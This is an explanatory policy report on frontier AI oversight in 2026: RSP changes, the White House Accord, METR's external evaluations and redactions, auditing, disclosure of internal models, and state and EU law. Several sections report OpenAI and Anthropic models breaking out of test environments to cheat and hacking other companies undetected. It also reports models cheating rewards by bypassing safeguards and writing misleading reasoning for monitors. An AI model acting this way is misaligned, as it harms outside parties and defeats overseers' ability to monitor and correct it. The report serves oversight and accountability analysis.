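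In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the think tank GovAI examined Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. GovAI worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks in response, but it also saw value in a company being honest about its constraints. A promise that Anthropic expected to break would have misled governments and employees who relied on it. But the promise mattered mainly in the circumstances Anthropic now cites for dropping it, because a company hardly needs a promise to make it pause when pausing has no drawbacks.

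In April, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### Models that got out of their tests

Laboratories carry out most of these procedures in preparation for a release. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic caused harm before release, while the companies were still testing them.

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, recounts that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing them internally, and they broke out of the test environment so that they could cheat. They had also broken into a second company. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the models'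 actions.

Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during its own tests. It too had been running them without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Anthropic did not notice the break-ins at the time. According to thezvi, it found them in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. By September it had reported a fourth break-in.

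Testers have good reason to switch off some safeguards. If Heron refuses to attempt a hacking task, they learn that the refusal works but not what Heron could do for somebody who got around it. However, this means a possibly dangerous model has the least protection around it during the test, when staff don't yet know how dangerous it is. The isolation of the test environment and the monitoring have to make up for the missing safeguards, and in these cases they did not.

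OpenAI had already warned in its April 2025 framework that a model able to bypass the company's restrictions and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to deal with every other risk. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release is not enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. If the report is right, people inside the company objected but could not make anyone act.

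The incidents are strong evidence that a review just before release comes too late for some risks. They also suggest that a company should have to justify a hazardous test before running it, much as it justifies a release. The frameworks had begun to cover some internal use before release. OpenAI already required safeguards against misalignment before it used a model with High hacking ability widely inside the company, and Google DeepMind had extended its reviews to some large internal deployments. But it is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment, so these rules may not cover tests.

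### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused training twice within three months, the second time in September after another escape. It also let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

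Anthropic's first response was the retrospective review. The August risk report has sections on monitoring models during training and testing, isolating them from other systems, and conducting a review before internal deployment. In March, months before the company learned of the break-ins, a METR employee had found several weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Anthropic's largest change came in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay followed one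 from September in which Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, so by his account it was not a penalty for the break-ins.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in releases, but the six-week figure refers to the start of training. If Anthropic's nearest competitor were three months behind, six weeks would use up almost half the lead. That makes the decision one of the better examples so far of a laboratory giving up some of its lead for safety, and no rule required it.

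The delay may have hurt the company less than it seems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, and the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community at the time. Outsiders also learned of the higher standard and the delay at the same time. If Anthropic had promised in advance to meet that standard, they could have known what should trigger a pause and complained if it didn't happen.

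### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

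1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. They should also keep models from getting into outside systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

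The first layer directly addresses the summer's incidents because it covers training as well as release. Much of the rest was already common. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices and that existing controls had not always worked.

The third layer goes beyond what some companies had promised. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. Anthropic must commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but its policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only in certain cases. The fourth layer would be new for any company whose board has no independent safety committee. However, the committee's task is to provide oversight and make sure the company fixes problems, which does not clearly give it the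 power to stop a release.

The accord has no legal force, and the companies set no deadline for putting the layers in place. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

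## Outside evaluators and what they may publish

The White House Accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. A company may give the evaluator the right to see the evidence, choose the questions, reach independent conclusions and publish those conclusions, or it may grant only some of these rights.

Suppose Heron's maker invites an evaluator to check its claim that Heron can't help a novice make a virus. The evaluator reads every test result and agrees. The verdict may be sound, but because the company chose the question, the evaluator hasn't checked whether Heron could break out of the company's network. Or suppose the evaluator disagrees, and the company uses its contractual right to block publication. The public wouldn't know that an evaluation had taken place.

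An evaluator may also have only a partial right to publish. It might be free to publish its verdict but not its evidence, or to reveal only that the company has removed something.

### METR's terms from 2025 to 2026

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, has worked under several versions of these terms. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review by its own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier tests, and let it interview key employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish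 the answers.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions too. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly weighed the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material was relevant to any of METR's disagreements. The cuts were small, such as details of how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR found them justified. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably its monitoring would catch misbehaviour.

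An earlier version of that review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in between. That is a good result, but readers of the final documents couldn't see everything that had been wrong with the first draft.

METR handled this differently when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Some of the evidence came from a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. It published its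 original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

The February report contained no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not made public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

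METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* the same month, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

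The companies had no right to approve the public text, which METR considered a real improvement on some earlier agreements. They received a draft a week ahead for information only. But they could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them very important to its conclusions.

Any company could also have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR first wrote each company a private report, so a company that disliked its report could have withdrawn after reading it. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began the exercise and left. If one did, the published findings probably make the industry look safer than it is.

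On 20 October, METR published its opinion on another part of Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal August report, and the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced that it would give independent evaluators much deeper access, similar to an employee's. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators in his September essay, and Altman had supported the idea.

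METR wrote its own conclusions in all the assessments below, but its other rights varied:

| METR's assessment | What METR could see | Who framed the question | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents and staff | Anthropic, in the report under review | Checklist answers stayed private |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | METR | Companies could redact facts or leave silently |
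| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Anthropic, in the report under review | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and staff, but no unreleased models to try | METR, though Anthropic dropped one planned check | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The last row is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, each generation could shorten the wait for the next, leaving less time to notice and correct a dangerous mistake.

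METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and that they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, the separate stages of training, staff numbers, the company's use of AI and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

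An employee might have been able to try the unreleased models, but according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked to do so nor received access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. The figure would have been informative because the company has often described its commitment to safety. Without the check, outsiders must rely mostly on what Anthropic chooses to say.

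Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one whose result a computer or another model can grade, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

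The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

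METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if two years' worth of progress now takes one year, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause.

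Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait a week for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

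It helped that METR could include unreleased models in the published analysis. The commentator Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest a single jump around the time of Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend.

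But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they depended on evidence it couldn't show. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

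A reader can assess the benchmark analysis fairly well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the more alarming finding, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed the details. Someone who trusts only the public evidence should be less sure than METR that progress has doubled, and much less sure about what happens next.

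### Just under two, or roughly two

Anthropic had already published its own account of the acceleration in its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August and says it covered the period to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

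METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

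The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because a doubling can put Anthropic over its threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR also said the public report understated the overall acceleration.

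Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to the threshold and how easily it could be wrong. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below its threshold, when the private report gave reason to think it might already be above. METR's own estimates were too uncertain to settle the question, so the fairest public statement in August would have been that Anthropic didn't know.

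After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not speaking for METR on this point, went further and said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

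Anthropic's policy counts an expected acceleration as well as an observed one, so the company could reach METR's practical conclusion without admitting that its own August report had been wrong. Nobody outside the company can tell how far METR's report prompted the change. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors can sue over misleading statements in the offering documents. But without METR, few people would have known that the August estimate was so close to the threshold.

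### Anthropic's reason, and a request from Parliament

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding it also suits Anthropic, which is trying to stay ahead of them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

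The company's reason is plausible. If METR had found that a particular kind of experiment was giving Anthropic most of its gains, rivals would want to know which kind. The intermediate measures could also reveal which stage of training was improving fastest, and so where rivals should use their compute. Every redacted item seems less likely to be that useful, but only someone who had read them could judge.

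A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the omitted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the omissions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

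The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), writing under the same title, argued that a good reason for not publishing commercial information was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. This seems right if the document stays confidential, since rivals would then learn nothing from it. To justify refusing, Anthropic would need to argue that the committee might leak it, or that other parliaments would then ask for the same. Both worries are realistic, but they are about how many people can be trusted to keep the document confidential, and Anthropic had already trusted a small team from METR with it.

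### Cotra's argument for public evidence

Six weeks before METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators' verdicts were not enough. Many people were then proposing that outsiders verify laboratories' safety claims, which Cotra thought premature. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to do well on such tests.

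On this view, an outside investigation should look more like science than like an inspection. The investigators would form hypotheses about what might go wrong, look for evidence for or against them, and publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying about the data, but they could judge for themselves what the data meant.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, laboratories could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves. This rarely happens through private channels, because sharing with competitors is socially and legally awkward. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. They would probably strike a different balance between speed and safety, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they have less to gain from going faster. Third, the public could judge whether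 an evaluator's investigation was thorough or just friendly, which nobody can do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

The August risk report supports the argument quite well. Anthropic and METR had largely the same figures for the summer, but one wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" where the other would have written "roughly two". If the figures had been published, the wording would have mattered much less.

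Trade secrets are the main obstacle. They bear directly on the first of Cotra's benefits, because a public report that lets laboratories copy one another's monitoring could also let them copy a training method. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as the report's authors.

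Evidence from an investigation of a break-in is easier to publish, though, because it is mostly about what the models did, and little of it would help anyone build a better one. In the November assessment, the evidence about risk was largely a commercial secret too, because the question was how quickly Anthropic was learning to build better models. Publishing a trade secret also ends its legal protection permanently, whereas sharing it with METR in confidence need not.

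The risk of misuse is a narrower reason for redaction. If an evaluator finds a way around a laboratory's weapons classifiers, the exact prompt should stay private at least until the company has dealt with it. But the public can learn about a failure without learning how to exploit it. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not screened a large set of contractors' conversations for about 11 months. That disclosure is important evidence about how well the company runs its safeguards, and it doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

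There is also the practical objection that a company may refuse access if it expects its data to be published. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the redactions worth accepting if METR could not have produced the report otherwise. An evaluator could publish more of the evidence if it agreed the terms before starting. For example, it might secure the right to publish ratios and trends immediately and the underlying figures after a fixed period, when they may no longer help rivals.

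### Auditing and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues, puts more weight on confidential access than on publication. They argue that public transparency is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them even if they were published. They want independent auditors to have deep, secure access so they can verify laboratories' claims about safety and security and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards.

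An audit can be anything from an afternoon with a company's documents to years of inspection, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

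In a short audit of Heron's virus test, the auditor might read the results, question the staff and repeat some of the tests on a copy of the model that the company supplies. This would catch careless work but might miss a company that supplied a weaker copy or ran its best model on servers the auditor didn't know about. To rule that out, the auditor would need to collect independent evidence of which models the company was running, and keep collecting it after the first visit. Methods for this are still immature, so the highest level is partly a research programme.

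The levels would make verdicts easier to compare. METR's October review, written from a single document, and its 11 weeks of work with internal data both count as third-party assessment, but they justify very different amounts of confidence. A label would show this difference even when the evidence stayed private.

Cotra's complaint applies here too, because an auditor can verify a claim only if it is clear enough to be false. A company can state exactly who has access to its weights, and an auditor can check that, but nobody yet knows how to state in a checkable form that a model would never turn against its developers. Auditing therefore works better for security and compliance with a company's own rules than for the least understood risks. METR's November assessment wasn't really an audit in this sense, since METR was investigating an open question on which Anthropic's own staff disagreed.

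### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator that criticises a company harshly may not be given access again. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies. But it still needs their data and staff to do this kind of work. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

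METR has been unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships affects its work. In the May report, METR explained that this need had influenced the option to leave silently and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These are small concessions, and METR stood by its findings, but readers can't judge how small the concessions were because they can't see the omitted claims.

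In November, METR also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Few people have the skills to assess a frontier laboratory, and the laboratories want to hire them, so conflicts like this will recur. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

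There is good evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced METR. It said publicly that Anthropic's February report failed to support its conclusion, still got 11 weeks of access, and then said that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic let it publish both criticisms. But Anthropic invited the scrutiny, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone. Even Anthropic is selective. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in Semafor that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

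Evaluators would have more bargaining power if companies had to accept some outside evaluation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny entirely. But if a company can choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason to please the company. A regulator or an industry fund could instead appoint and pay auditors, and rotate them every few years. The auditor would then lose little by annoying the company, but the public would not learn much from the audit unless the auditor also had a right to publish.

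## Unreleased models and legal duties to disclose

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model when the company releases it. Until Heron is released, it has no system card, no customers to notice strange behaviour, and no outside testers unless its maker invites them. But its maker can already use it to write code and run experiments that speed up work on its successor. Heron can also break into someone else's network during a test, as models at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

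Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report. Customers couldn't buy that model, so no release would have prompted OpenAI to describe it. Internal models may also have weaker protections than public ones. AI policy researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said in Gioino's article that companies had often not put safeguards on the models they used in-house.

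### How far ahead the internal models are

Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 about six months before the public could. A six-month gap would matter more now because models improve faster.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates a more recent gap from a chart in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models scored on average about five points higher on the company's capability index than its public ones, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. Points on this index don't convert neatly into months. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so it misses any earlier use by a small team.

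Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Twenty gave a clear answer to the narrower question of whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a more qualified answer.

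The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy was that a released model would also help competitors. The next was that chips serving customers can't run experiments. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, in which case selling the model would be more attractive only if customers paid very high prices. However, ten participants mentioned financial pressure to release models, since the laboratories have to show investors growing revenue. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some participants through recommendations, so the participants' reasons are more useful than the numbers, which are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

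### Employees who fear a release

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

They gave two main causes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and some write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

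Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and pointed to the recent delay in pretraining. In the replies Mills reported, neither company denied that such models existed.

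The report relies on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean almost any number. It is easier to believe that the internal models are far ahead than to judge whether anyone can control them. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Anthropic's reply also identifies the weakness in keeping a model internal. Doing so stops criminals from using the model, but it does much less about a model that might deceive its developers, because they would still be working with it. The company would still use the model to speed up its research, and the public would not get a system card.

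### What a company could disclose about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for companies to answer about any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. The questions would therefore still apply to Heron after its release, for as long as it helped to build its successor.

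The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They include how a model scores on tests of AI research, how long it runs without a human steering it, whether staff have tested if it can fool its monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. Since companies will object to answering everything, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four facts:

1. which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
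2. broadly, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in the areas that matter
3. what safeguards the internal models have
4. what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Suppose Heron proposes 10,000 changes to the code that trains its successor, and experts review 2,000 of them. If the company disclosed this 20 per cent review rate, the public would learn a good deal about who is in control, and competitors would learn almost nothing about how to train a model. A sudden jump in hacking ability is more sensitive to disclose, because a company that admits to one also tells its rivals that such a jump is possible.

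Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of models changes significantly, with a summary for the public and the details for regulators and trusted evaluators. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a card appears only when a model is released and may leave out work unrelated to that model.

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much staff time or money disclosure would take. They expect companies to spend most of it at the start, when they have to inventory their internal models, and fairly little after that, because they already produce much of the material. The commercial harm depends on the question. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its compute to internal research, competitors might do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing such figures less precisely,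 after a delay, or only in confidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish industry-wide totals. It suggests starting with how companies divide their compute, how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert human control. Totals hide each company's figures less well when few companies report. If five laboratories use an average of 40 per cent of their compute for some purpose, and one of them knows its own share is 20 per cent, it can work out that the other four average 45 per cent.

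The larger weakness is that outsiders can't easily verify the reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. The risk of embarrassment may deter lies, but not accurate statements that mislead, such as Anthropic's statement in August about how much AI had sped up its research. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose problems can also discourage a company from looking for them.

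### Three American states and the European Union

Three American states have passed laws requiring some of this reporting. The European Union (EU) has a broader law, but its application to internal models is less clear.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main disclosure duties | Deadlines | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework, public report on each released model, confidential reports on incidents and internal use | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; internal use every three months | Yes, in the framework and the confidential reports |
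| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework, confidential reports on internal use, incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours; internal use every three months | Yes, in the framework and the confidential reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Assessment of risks from internal use, independent audit | Audits every year from 2028 | Yes, through the risk assessment |
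| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | Public summary of training data, risk assessment, reports of serious incidents to the AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on severity | Disputed |

In California, a large developer must publish its framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The developer does not have to publish this report for a model it never releases.

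For internal models, the company must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their use. The office's website has a confidential channel for these summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

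California also lets companies redact trade secrets and details whose release could threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security from what they publish. A company must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later use that text to check whether the company had really been protecting a secret, though this doesn't help the public at the time. New York also allows redactions for trade secrets. The EU requires officials to protect the confidential information they receive.

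Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Illinois law also names development as one of the activities that bring a company under it, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But the main disclosure duties in the American laws begin at deployment, and the authorities oversee earlier stages only indirectly, through audits and assessments of internal use.

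The state laws also have gaps in how they define a reportable incident. In California, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model escaped from a hacking test and stole data, the incident might meet neither definition.

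The threshold of 10^26 operations may be a bigger problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had used fewer operations than this to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. California adds later rounds of training to the total, so its count might be higher than Kaplan's. If the count is still below the threshold, many of Anthropic's best models are not "frontier models" under the law, and the company's duty to report on their internal use is doubtful. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it would cover more of them.

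### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates products, and most of its duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before then. This raises the question of how the Act applies to a model that never reaches the market, or that causes harm before it does.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the law, offers support for both covering and exempting unreleased models. One sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next excludes models used solely for research before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model used purely for internal processes can be exempt, unless it poses systemic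 risk. The law firm Weil advises clients that the Act generally does not apply to internal use, unless the model is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Even on that reading, the Act might cover a laboratory whose internal model writes most of the code in the products it sells.

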